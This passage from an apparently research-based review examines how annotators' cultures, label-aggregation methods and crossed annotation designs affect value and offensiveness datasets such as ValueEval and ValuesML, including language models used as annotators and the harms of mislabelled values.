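The lowest agreement comes from a study of emotions. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) described 400 events to people in the US, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India, and asked how they would feel. At least five native speakers in each country chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Most Americans said they would feel guilty about not tipping a waiter, while most Germans chose neutral. The majority answers from Germany and India matched for only 29% of the events. The highest agreement was 55%, between the Emirates and either Ethiopia or Germany.

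These figures are not directly comparable with the 93.9% for ETHICS. Belay and colleagues looked for events that would evoke different emotions in different cultures, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues removed scenarios that caused disagreement. Two groups are also less likely to agree by chance with six options than with two. Belay and colleagues don't compare the countries with random groups, so it is unclear how often two groups of five Germans would have given the same answer.

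*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered far more people and did compare agreement within and between groups. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Half of the comments were chosen because earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. The researchers then divided agreement within each region by agreement between that region and the others, correcting both figures for chance. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more within the region than with outsiders.

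| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (countries influenced by Chinese culture) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

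In most regions, participants agreed with each other somewhat more than with everyone else, but in the Sinosphere they did not. Agreement was very low everywhere, partly because of how the researchers chose the comments. Davani and colleagues also sorted participants into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The ratio of agreement within a cluster to agreement with everyone else was 1.46 for one cluster, higher than for any region, and 0.75 for another. Similar moral views can therefore matter more than a shared region, but some people with similar answers to the questionnaire still rate comments very differently.

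"Western" annotators don't necessarily agree with each other either. One commenter asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The comment's aggregated label was "offensive" in North America but not in Western Europe. Chance could explain a single case like this, since as few as three people per region rated each comment.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, examined whose judgements existing labels resemble. They took 300 items from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday norms labelled by US crowdworkers, and 300 from the hate speech dataset DynaHate, favouring items likely to divide opinion. They then had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel the items through a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The researchers grouped the volunteers by the country where each had lived longest,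 averaged each group's ratings of an item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

| Group | Ratings of social norms | Correlation, social norms | Correlation, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
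| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets align best with people from English-speaking countries. This is plausible, but the size of the groups exaggerates the gap. The English-speaking group supplied about 28 ratings per norm, so individual quirks largely cancel out in its averages. The Latin American group supplied fewer than one per norm, so many of its "averages" are a single person's opinion, and noisy averages correlate less strongly with anything. The standard correction is

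corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in a group's averages that isn't noise. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among the Latin American participants, and can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating. If each norm they rated had only one rating, the corrected correlation is 0.45/√0.33, or about 0.78. With two ratings per norm, the reliability rises to about 0.50 and the corrected correlation is 0.64. The English-speaking group's figure barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.77. Most of the gap between these two groups on social norms could therefore be an effect of sample size. The hate speech figures have the same problem, with 4,025 ratings from the English-speaking group and 65 from the Latin American one.

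### Why group differences say little about one annotator

Labels may vary more between individuals than between countries. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, a 2018 study by Joni Salminen and colleagues, reports this finding from 18,125 ratings in which crowdworkers from 50 countries scored the same social media comments for toxicity.

Two later studies tested whether demographic information helps predict how an individual will label a text. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each person's habits from that person's other labels. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.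 The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For example, the F1-score for women's labels was 0.62 with real groups, random groups or no groups.

That model had already been trained on each person's labels for other comments, so information about their group may have added little. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore also tested predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five tasks, including rating politeness and offensiveness, with data from 2,614 people. For new people, adding age, gender, race and education barely improved on predictions from the text alone. For people in the training data, these attributes did help, but mostly when an unusual combination identified one person. Giving the model an identification number for each person helped much more.

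Neither study tested the effect of nationality, because the first used only Americans and the second did not give the model people's countries. The studies give reason to doubt that one Indian annotator can represent India, but they do not show that an annotator's country is uninformative.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its individual members. The reverse mistake is to see that group membership predicts individual answers poorly and conclude that the groups don't differ. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 45% of people in country B find a comment offensive. A large survey would easily detect this difference. But if half of the annotators come from each country, using nationality to guess each annotator's answer will be right only 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for always guessing "offensive".

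The effect on a dataset's labels depends on how many people label each text. The following table shows how often two groups of annotators would reach different majority votes on this comment:

| Annotators per group | Both groups from A | One group from A, one from B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 52% |
| 11 | 37% | 57% |
| 101 | 4% | 83% |

With three annotators, as in ValueEval, replacing the group with people from the other country changes the label only slightly more often than replacing it with people from the same country. With 101 annotators, the cultural difference is obvious. Even with small groups, individual quirks average out across thousands of similar texts, and country B's groups will still label fewer of them "offensive". A study with a handful of annotators per country can therefore miss a difference that would distort comparisons across a whole dataset.

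### Judging a text and interpreting it

Annotators who rate how offensive they find a comment are reporting their own reactions, so an Indian and an American can disagree and both be right. The emotion study asked for the same kind of answer. Judgements about whether an action is wrong or socially acceptable also depend largely on the annotator's own standards.

ValueEval's annotators interpreted other people's arguments, which is a different task from reporting their own feelings. An atheist can recognise an appeal to religious faith without finding it persuasive. Interpretations can also be wrong in a way that reports of one's own feelings cannot, because an annotator may choose a value the speaker did not rely on.

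Large cultural differences in offensiveness ratings therefore need not carry over to value labels. People might agree on what an argument appeals to and disagree only about whether that appeal is good. But interpretation can require knowledge of the writer's culture, so the differences could be larger for some texts. Identifying a value and judging it can also overlap if people find it harder to notice values they don't share. For this reason, ValuesML, the successor to ValueEval, also checked its annotators' personal values.

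Annotators labelling hate speech have to understand a post before they can judge it. Two of the researchers in Lee and colleagues' study assigned likely reasons for the disagreement in 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries. They attributed 44.3% of it to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal views on divisive topics. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason. This suggests that people from different countries often disagreed about what a post meant, although the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts instead of asking the annotators.

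Experiments on sarcasm come closer to testing interpretation alone. *iSarcasm* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which Joshi and co-authors compared sarcasm labels from Indian and American annotators. Annotators of different nationalities disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality, and Indians disagreed with each other more than Americans did. But nobody had recorded what the writers intended, so the experiment couldn't show which group understood the texts better.

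Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, solved this problem by asking people to label their own tweets as sarcastic or not. Annotators who differed in age, gender, native language and country (the UK or the US) then guessed what the writers had meant. Age and being a native speaker of English had a significant influence. The result for country is unclear, because the abstract lists it as significant while the introduction names gender instead. Native language and gender mattered less when annotators could also see the surrounding tweets and the writer's profile, but age was still significant, and ValueEval's annotators did not have this kind of context.

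Annotators may not notice when they lack the knowledge to interpret a text. Participants in D3CODE could answer that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used this option for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere, although all the comments were in English. People in the latter two regions may have understood the comments better than expected, or they may have been less willing to admit confusion. Either way, researchers can't assume that outsiders will report the texts they have trouble with.

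None of these studies had insiders and outsiders label the values in the same arguments. The closest is Hanel and co-authors' experiment with British and Brazilian students, but it used short phrases instead of whole arguments, so it is a poor guide to how many ValueEval labels would change.

### Disagreement among ValueEval's own annotators

An experiment comparing insiders with outsiders would need a baseline for how much annotators from the same country disagree about values. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) provide part of this baseline in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, which analyses the individual labels from ValueEval's crowdworkers before MACE combined them. As far as they know, no other available dataset has value labels from several people for each text. All of ValueEval's annotators worked in the US, so if they are right, researchers would have to collect new labels to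 compare insiders with outsiders.

Homayounirad and colleagues had labels from 39 people and selected the four who had labelled the most arguments in common. They measured agreement on the eight categories that annotators assigned most often, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Agreement was substantial (conventionally a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80) for "Benevolence: dependability", but only fair (0.21 to 0.40) for "Achievement", "Security: societal" and "Universalism: concern". "Security: societal" includes "Have a stable society", the value with the large gap between the African and US arguments of 2022. Even US annotators often disagree on whether an argument appeals to societal security, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting that gap.

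One of their examples is an argument that a multi-party system would bring in many new ideas. One annotator labelled it universalism, while another chose achievement and personal security. Both readings are reasonable, since having more parties could give more people a voice, or it could solve problems more effectively and so make people safer.

Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about achievement because it is tied to personal goals, whereas universalism rests on widely shared principles. The kappa scores offer little support for this, since agreement on "Universalism: concern" was also only fair. Some arguments do seem to invite several readings, so carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement. A version of Llama 3.1 trained to predict from the text which arguments would divide the annotators reached an average F1-score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random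 guessing. However, the researchers had balanced the data with machine-written paraphrases, which may have made the task easier.

ValueEval's US annotators confirmed each other's labels only about half the time, so it would not be evidence of a cultural difference if a Chinese reader confirmed half of the values an American had found in an argument from Zhihu. It would be better evidence if several Chinese readers agreed with each other clearly more often than they agreed with Americans.

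## Does labelling by people from each culture solve the problem?

Labelling by people from each culture solves only part of the problem, because they are less likely to misread texts from a culture they know. But if each group labels only its own texts, nobody can tell whether two sets of labels differ because of the texts or because of the annotators. ValuesML, the successor to ValueEval, has this problem. Researchers can solve it by having several groups label some of the same texts.

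### How ValuesML produced its labels

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project from May 2023 to April 2024 and released the data for a 2024 competition under the name Touché24-ValueEval. Scharfbillig and colleagues published the full account in *Behavior Research Methods* in 2026. The dataset contains 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 political parties. The texts are in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish.

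Sixty-six annotators in nine language teams read the texts in the original language, highlighted passages that express a value, and labelled them using the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. They also recorded whether a passage presents the value as attained or constrained, since a writer can appeal to security by praising a policy that makes people safer or by attacking one that endangers them. Most texts (82%) had two annotators, and 12% had one. Twenty-one curators, also experts on values, then settled disagreements within each team.

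This approach avoids several weaknesses of the earlier datasets, because annotators saw whole articles instead of condensed translations and knew both the language and the theory. The project required research experience with values and high proficiency in the language, but annotators did not have to come from the country concerned, so a scholar from Montreal could have qualified to label French newspapers. The English team's news came mostly from Ireland and its manifestos from the UK and the US, so it is hard to say who would count as an insider.

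Scholars of values are also unusual readers. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) found that crowdworkers often judged that posts on the Russian network VKontakte about politics, parental pride or enjoying life expressed no values, while experts judged that they did. Experts may apply Schwartz's theory better, but a value that only they notice may not be part of what a text conveys to its usual readers.

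All the teams trained with the same guide and with flashcards, each showing a sentence and several candidate values. The organisers took these sentences from English-language news. They discussed disagreements with the team leaders, and revised or dropped sentences on which no agreement was possible. During the project, the leaders met the organisers every week to decide difficult cases, then passed the decisions on to their teams.

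Joint training makes annotation teams from different cultures more consistent, but it can remove real cultural differences along with mistakes. Suppose Greek annotators see a story about a generous host as an appeal to reputation, while Dutch annotators see an appeal to kindness. If the teams meet and decide that such stories express kindness, they will label them the same way from then on, and the data will no longer contain the Greek reading.

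Annotators were also instructed in the guidelines to prefer the value a text expresses most directly over more distant interpretations. This probably helps annotators agree. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals people draw from stories in different languages, found that annotators agreed most when a moral stated its value explicitly. But the guideline means that ValuesML contains fewer implied values, the kind outsiders are most likely to misread.

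### How far the annotators agreed

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values and ranged from 0.340 in the German team to 0.680 in the Greek team. The table combines these figures with the share of sentences that carry a value, which *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports for each language.

| Language | Annotators | Sentences with a value | Alpha, 19 values |
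|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6 | 30.4% | 0.656 |
| English | 10 | 30.6% | 0.371 |
| Dutch | 4 | 36.6% | 0.380 |
| Turkish | 9 | 47.3% | 0.408 |
| German | 10 | 53.3% | 0.340 |
| Greek | 5 | 61.5% | 0.680 |
| Italian | 8 | 63.2% | 0.609 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 64.1% | 0.473 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 85.9% | 0.533 |
| All | 66 | 51.2% | 0.486 |

The competition overview gives a higher overall alpha of 0.546, but that figure is for Schwartz's ten broader values. Neither figure is comparable with ValueEval's alphas of 0.49 and 0.41, because every ValueEval annotator answered yes or no for every value. For ValuesML, the researchers compared labels only where two annotators had highlighted passages that overlapped by at least half of their words. If one annotator highlights 40 passages in an article and another highlights just ten of them, alpha depends only on those ten. The French team's high alpha means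 its members usually chose the same value once they had marked the same passage, but it doesn't show how often they agreed that a passage expressed any value.

Scharfbillig and colleagues also compared annotators' labels with the annotators' own value priorities and found only weak, unsystematic links. The links may be stronger for untrained readers. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had people rate the values expressed in social media posts. Agreement was low, with an average rank correlation of 0.201 between raters. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

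The training in ValuesML may have reduced this kind of projection, although the texts also differed. The weak links are some evidence against personal bias, but they are little help in detecting assumptions that a whole team shares.

### Why the French and Hebrew labels are hard to compare

The Hebrew team labelled values in 85.9% of its sentences, nearly three times the French share. Israeli political writing may appeal to values more often. The Hebrew team may also have counted more things as appeals to a value, or highlighted longer passages, since a label on a passage applies to every sentence in it. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage, writing conventions and annotators' sensitivity could all contribute. Because only the Hebrew team labelled Hebrew texts and only the French team labelled French ones, the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

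The team leaders' ideas of what counts as a value influenced which articles entered the dataset as well as how their teams labelled them. For most of the languages, the organisers drew a random sample of articles and narrowed it down by topic. The team leaders then read short excerpts and chose up to 300 articles that looked "value-laden". This was reasonable because only about a third of ordinary texts contain identifiable values and expert time is expensive. The mix of topics also varied by language, with 22% of the Hebrew articles about national defence or security, compared with 6% of the French ones.

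One can partly adjust for how readily a team assigns labels by looking only at sentences with at least one value:

| Value | French, all sentences | Hebrew, all sentences | French, sentences with a value | Hebrew, sentences with a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: societal | 6.5% | 17.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Power: dominance | 2.4% | 12.2% | 8% | 14% |
| Tradition | 0.6% | 3.1% | 2% | 4% |

Among all sentences, appeals to societal security are 2.6 times as common in Hebrew as in French. Among sentences labelled with a value, the difference disappears. Dominance and tradition remain more common in Hebrew, but by a factor of about two instead of five. Counting only sentences with a value assumes that a team that labels more freely adds every kind of label in the same proportions, and nobody has tested this. The true figures for security also probably differ, since many more of the Hebrew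 articles were about defence.

Team leaders compared labels across languages, using passages whose English translations shared at least half of their words. But passages this similar can still describe different things. In the published example, a Greek passage about President Erdoğan's closeness to Vladimir Putin has the label "Power: dominance", while a German one about Turkey's wish to bring Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky together has "Universalism: tolerance". Two teams with identical standards could have given these passages different labels.

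The idea of comparing the values that different countries' media associate with a topic inspired ValuesML, according to a programming tutorial by GESIS, a German social science institute. A classifier trained on the data could carry the teams' labelling habits into such comparisons. If it learns that Hebrew sentences usually have a value and French ones usually don't, it will find more values in new Hebrew articles than in French ones with the same content.

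The best system in the competition worked with the original languages and had an F1-score of 0.39 over the 19 values, while the best one that used only English translations reached 0.28. Translation may lose clues to a text's values, and the winning system also took account of the preceding sentences. But a system given the original language can also learn how readily each team assigns labels, which raises its score without making it better at recognising values in the texts. This may explain part of the gap. Researchers still use the data as a benchmark. For example, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses its format to study when surrounding text helps a classifier detect values.

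Some patterns are similar in all nine languages. Lake, Sneddon and Karl report in *Political Psychology* that security and power were the most prominent values in the project's texts, and tradition and hedonism the least. This similarity makes it less likely that the teams applied completely different standards, although shared training and focus on politics would also make the results more alike. The ranking did not match people's own priorities in nationally representative surveys with 156,623 participants. So even if people from a country label its political texts perfectly, the labels may be a poor guide to what its inhabitants value.

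### Separating texts from annotators

A simple example shows how labels from insiders alone can mislead. Suppose researchers want to know whether texts from country A appeal to tradition more often than texts from country B. They have annotators from both countries label both sets of texts, which is a crossed design:

| | Texts from A | Texts from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators from A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
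| Annotators from B | 25% | 15% | 10 points |

If each group had labelled only its own texts, as in ValuesML, the researchers would have seen only the 40% and the 15%, and reported a gap of 25 points. That gap has two parts:

40 − 15 = (40 − 30) + (30 − 15) = 10 + 15

Differences between the texts account for 10 points of the gap. The other 15 arise because annotators from A find tradition more often in everything they read. Either group alone would have reported the correct gap of 10 points, even though the groups disagree about how common tradition is. In this case, having one group of outsiders label all the texts would allow a better comparison than having each culture label its own.

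Now suppose that annotators from B overlook many appeals to tradition in A's texts, perhaps because they don't know the customs involved:

| | Texts from A | Texts from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators from A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Annotators from B | 15% | 15% | 0 points |

Annotators from B alone would now report no gap, and nothing in their labels would suggest a mistake. Labels from insiders alone would still give a gap of 25 points, exactly as before. Only the crossed design reveals that something is wrong, because the gap between the texts depends on who labelled them. The size of this interaction is

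(40 − 30) − (15 − 15) = 10 points

The interaction doesn't show who is mistaken. The same four numbers would also result if there were really no gap and annotators from A read too much tradition into texts from their own country. To find out, researchers would have to look at the texts the groups labelled differently and ask both groups to explain their choices. Where possible, they could also ask the writers what they meant.

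An interaction can also appear without any misreading. If annotators from B were stricter and accepted only half of the appeals that annotators from A accept, wherever the text comes from, they would find tradition in 20% of A's texts and 15% of B's, reducing the gap from 10 percentage points to 5. Both groups of annotators would still find tradition a third more often in A's texts than in B's. Comparing ratios as well as differences therefore helps. In the example where annotators from B overlook tradition, the ratios differ too, so uniform strictness cannot explain the result.

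A single pool of annotators is enough to test whether a classifier can reproduce that pool's labels on unfamiliar sources. It is also enough to compare texts from different cultures if the annotators read them all equally well, but their own labels cannot confirm this. Insider annotators alone are enough for comparisons within one culture. For example, Scharfbillig and colleagues found that values are generally more common in manifestos than in news articles. Differences between language teams can't explain this where the same team labelled both. Researchers need a crossed design to support claims about how cultures differ, or about whether outsiders read a text as insiders do.

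Having every team label every text would take a lot of work, but a small sample could reveal a lot. If ValuesML had taken ten texts from each language and had two members of every other team label them, this would have added 1,440 readings to the roughly 5,100 the project needed, an increase of a little over a quarter. Ten texts contain about 280 sentences, which is probably enough to show whether the Hebrew team assigns labels far more readily than the French one. It isn't enough for rare values, because at the dataset's average rate only three or four of those sentences would appeal to tradition.

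Most annotators would have to read the other teams' texts in translation, and translation can change the values they see. To measure this effect, each team could also label translations of some texts from its own country, with different members reading the original and the translation.

### Releasing every annotator's labels

The files for the 2024 competition contain one merged answer for each sentence and value, so users can't see where the experts disagreed. Releasing the individual labels would let researchers check whether some annotators mark far more passages than others, or whether a team's disagreements involve only a few values. They could also test whether a classifier does worse on sentences the experts disagreed on. Individual labels from ValueEval already let researchers study which values US crowdworkers disagree about.

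Individual labels are most useful alongside information about the annotators' backgrounds, which ValueEval didn't collect. In ValuesML, privacy could be an obstacle, because the paper names the annotators as co-authors and a small team's labels might be easy to trace. Publishing how many annotators chose each value, without identifying them, would partly solve this. But even complete individual labels can't replace a crossed design, because they don't show how French annotators would label a Hebrew text if none of them read it.

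### Asking for personal and community views

Annotators may also be unsure whose perspective to take. A young Korean who labels a text about caring for parents could report what the text conveys to her or what she thinks most Koreans would see in it. *Re3Culture*, a dataset from October 2026, separates personal and community views, but its participants wrote answers to questions instead of labelling existing texts. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They checked each person's ties to the culture, such as nationality, length of residence and family background, and sought variety in age, gender and region or ethnicity.

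Participants chose questions that they considered realistic and important in their culture. Some of the candidate questions came from the 2023 ValueEval dataset. Participants ranked the values relevant to a question and wrote an answer guided by that ranking, once from their own point of view and once from what they believed to be their community's. The two perspectives were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues warn that beliefs about a community can contain stereotypes or lag behind changes in its members' values.

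Having writers state their own values also records what they had in mind, which ValueEval and ValuesML do not do. In one case, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed harm to society and public order. An annotator who saw only their conclusions could not have known that their reasons differed. Researchers could give the full answers to annotators from inside and outside the writer's culture and count how often each group identifies the writer's values.

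The stated rankings are an imperfect standard for checking labels, however, because most answers contain little evidence of which value the writer put first. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers to be consistent with the writer's ranking, but still accepted 84.5% after the researchers swapped the top two values. The researchers also selected questions likely to produce different answers in different cultures, so the data may exaggerate how much the cultures differ in general.

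The results support recruiting a broad range of people from each culture. On a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.354). Small groups give noisier averages, but restricting the sample to one demographic group distorted the results more than choosing people at random did. A panel of only values scholars could cause a similar distortion, even if they all came from the right country.

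The questionnaire was also poor at predicting how people rank values in specific situations. It correctly predicted which of two values a participant would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore can't replace labels from people in each culture with survey data about the country.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can label every text in every language for little money. Using the same model throughout removes differences between teams, but, like a single pool of people, the model may label some cultures' texts better than others. It is also unclear whose readings of the texts the model's labels reproduce.

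*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) found that models can come close to human readers. Two models jointly chose the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and two of 12 human annotators then labelled each text independently. The models' label matched 78.1% of the human choices, while the two people agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts. Both people chose the same value, and it differed from the models' label, on only about 1.3% of the texts. The texts may have been easier than most, though, because the two models had to agree on a label for each.

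Milkova and Rudnev used GPT-4 to label ten values in VKontakte posts. Its five runs on each post agreed with each other much more than three experts did, with an average kappa of 0.649 compared with 0.301. This consistency is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because the runs came from the same model at a setting that keeps its answers stable. The experts' own agreement was also higher in a separate round in which they could assign several values to a post.

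GPT-4 mislabelled conservation values as openness to change more often than the reverse. Most experts saw conservation values from Schwartz's circle, such as security or tradition, in 314 posts. GPT-4 assigned 31 of these (9.9%) openness to change and no conservation values. For example, experts read posts about wanting to be healthy as concern for security, while GPT-4 seemed to treat them as being about self-improvement. It made the reverse error in only 6 of the 335 posts in which most experts saw openness to change. If Russian posts express conservation values more often than American ones, a model that mislabels some of these values as openness could understate the difference.

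The study can't establish whether this is a Western reading. GPT-4 also assigned openness to 10% of the posts that experts had linked to concern for others, so it may simply overuse the category. Testing the cultural explanation would require American posts and American experts as well, which is again a crossed design. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) offers some indirect support for that explanation. On average, three more recent models gave more individualist advice on personal dilemmas than survey data from ten countries would suggest. The gap was largest for Nigeria, but for Japan the advice was less individualist than the data. However, a model that gives individualist advice may still recognise an appeal to duty in someone else's text.

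Researchers could fill in a whole crossed design without recruiting anyone by asking a model to read each text as a Chinese, French or Nigerian annotator would, but Yao and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this. When models played members of the four Asian cultures, their answers varied less than those of real people. The answers were also closer to participants' beliefs about their community than to participants' own values, and generally closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people. Such a design might therefore mostly compare what people believe about each culture rather than the values its members hold.

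Better models may reduce these problems, but *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, found that newer or larger models do not automatically do better. Further training on Sri Lankan material improved one family of models substantially but helped another less consistently. A safer approach is to have a model label most of the texts and several insiders from each culture label a random sample. Comparing the model's error rates across cultures would then show whether its labels are good enough to compare those cultures.

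## What harm can mislabelled values do?

Mislabelled values can lead researchers to choose the wrong classifier and to misjudge how groups of texts differ. They may also harm the people who wrote the texts, but this is less certain because most published uses of value labels are in research that makes no decisions about anyone. The closest evidence of such harm comes from social media companies, whose moderators often judge posts in dialects they don't know well.

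### How shared errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes/no questions about the values in foreign texts, and the outsiders who labelled it answered 200 of them wrongly. Model A has learned to read texts as the outsiders do, and matches their answers on 90% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled questions. Model B reads more as insiders do and is right on 85% of the questions in each group.

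| | Right answers, 800 correctly labelled | Right answers, 200 mislabelled | Benchmark score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 | 20 | 90% | 74% |
| Model B | 680 | 170 | 71% | 85% |

Model B gives 170 right answers to the mislabelled questions, and each counts as an error. A researcher who relied on the score would choose model A, although it is right less often.

A much smaller share of wrong labels would be enough to make the benchmark rank the two models wrongly. If a share e of the labels is wrong in this way, model A is right on 0.9 − 0.8e of the questions, while model B is right on 0.85 whatever e is. Model B is therefore more accurate once e exceeds 6.25%, or about 63 questions in 1,000, but model A has the higher benchmark score at every error rate.

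Random errors are less dangerous. Suppose the annotators had instead pressed the wrong key on 200 questions at random. Neither model could predict which ones, so a model that is right on a share a of the questions would score, on average,

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

Model B, which is right on 85%, would score 71%, and a model that is right on 74% would score about 64%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 7, so chance could still reverse the order of two similar models on a small test set. ValueEval's F1-score has a more complicated formula, but random errors usually don't change the order of clearly different classifiers there either.

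Nobody knows how many of ValueEval's labels contain shared errors. Misread foreign texts alone would probably not reverse many rankings on the main 2023 test set, because most of its arguments are American. The risk is greater on the Nahj al-Balagha set, where US crowdworkers interpreted every argument. Classifiers trained on those crowdworkers' labels are more likely to resemble model A than are language models that only receive instructions, so part of the classifiers' advantage on this set could come from repeating the crowdworkers' mistakes.

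### False and hidden differences between groups

Many researchers use classifiers to count how often a value appears in different groups of texts. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain what a classifier's errors do to such comparisons. In their example, a value appears in 14% of the sentences in party manifestos and 6% of those in news articles. The classifier finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore reports 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news, and the difference falls from 8 points to 3.6. In general, if t is the share of real cases that a classifier finds and f is the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags,

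reported difference = (t − f) × true difference

This holds only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Suppose instead that 14% of the sentences in both American and Nigerian texts express a value, but the classifier finds half of the American cases and only a quarter of the Nigerian ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining sentences in each group, it reports 11.3% for the American texts and 7.8% for the Nigerian ones. These figures are almost the same as before, even though the two groups no longer differ. Someone who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell whether the classifier had understated a real difference or created a false one.

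Yeste and Rosso tested such counts on 14,569 sentences from ValuesML, using English translations and treating the experts' labels as correct. When they tuned their main classifier for the best F1-score, it overcounted values by 28%. They then adjusted it to assign each value as often as the experts had in a separate sample. This brought the total within 1% of the experts' count without lowering the F1-score, but differences between languages were still about 40% smaller than in the experts' labels. The experts had found stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four small language models they tried, assigned it more often to news sentences.

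The most accurate remedy corrected the counts for each language using expert-labelled documents in that language. It detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. But Yeste and Rosso point out that the correction reproduces each annotation team's labelling habits along with the real differences. If a team had systematically misread its texts, the correction would move the results closer to that misreading.

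### Who could lose from each application

Kiesel and colleagues name three applications for classifiers that detect values: searching for arguments by value, generating arguments and profiling people's personalities. They hope these applications could broaden debates by including people whose values others tend to overlook, but warn that the same tools could exclude people or arguments because of their values. They considered their own BERT classifier's precision of 0.40 on individual values too low for practical use, since most of the labels it assigned were wrong. Classifiers have since improved, so the harm that wrong labels could do in each application is worth considering.

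If a search engine relied on a classifier to find arguments that appeal to a given value, users would miss the arguments the classifier failed to label, and the writers of those arguments would lose readers. Suppose a collection has 50 American and 50 Chinese arguments that appeal to honouring elders, and the classifier finds 60% of the American ones and 20% of the Chinese ones. A search for this value would return 30 American arguments and 10 Chinese ones. The user might conclude that Chinese writers care less about honouring elders, and a Chinese writer whose argument is missing would probably never find out.

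Argument generators would use labels to choose points that suit an audience. If the labels were wrong, a health campaign for Brazilian teenagers might praise "living your own life" as freedom when most of its readers associate it with self-discipline. The campaign would be less persuasive, and its audience might get worse information about their health. However, correct labels would also help someone who wanted to manipulate the audience.

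Profiling could do more damage, because the wrong label is then applied to a person. A Brazilian job applicant might mention social power, meaning responsibility, and an employer's classifier trained on British annotators' labels might record a wish to dominate others. Even a correct label would be weak evidence about the applicant, because people can appeal to values they don't hold.

The European Commission's ValuesML project aims to help policymakers understand citizens' values, Scharfbillig and colleagues write on its web page, last updated in August 2026. The team plans to build its classifier into Europe Media Monitor, the Commission's news-tracking system, to infer what matters to citizens and how. A public version of the classifier is already online.

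A misreading here would affect whole populations. If a classifier learned to label French texts as rarely as the French team did, policymakers could conclude that French debates involve values less often than others, and might then give French concerns less weight. In Yeste and Rosso's tests, even the counts that were almost exactly right overall were off by an average of 16.5% for individual languages, and by as much as 45%.

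### What researchers have done with the labels

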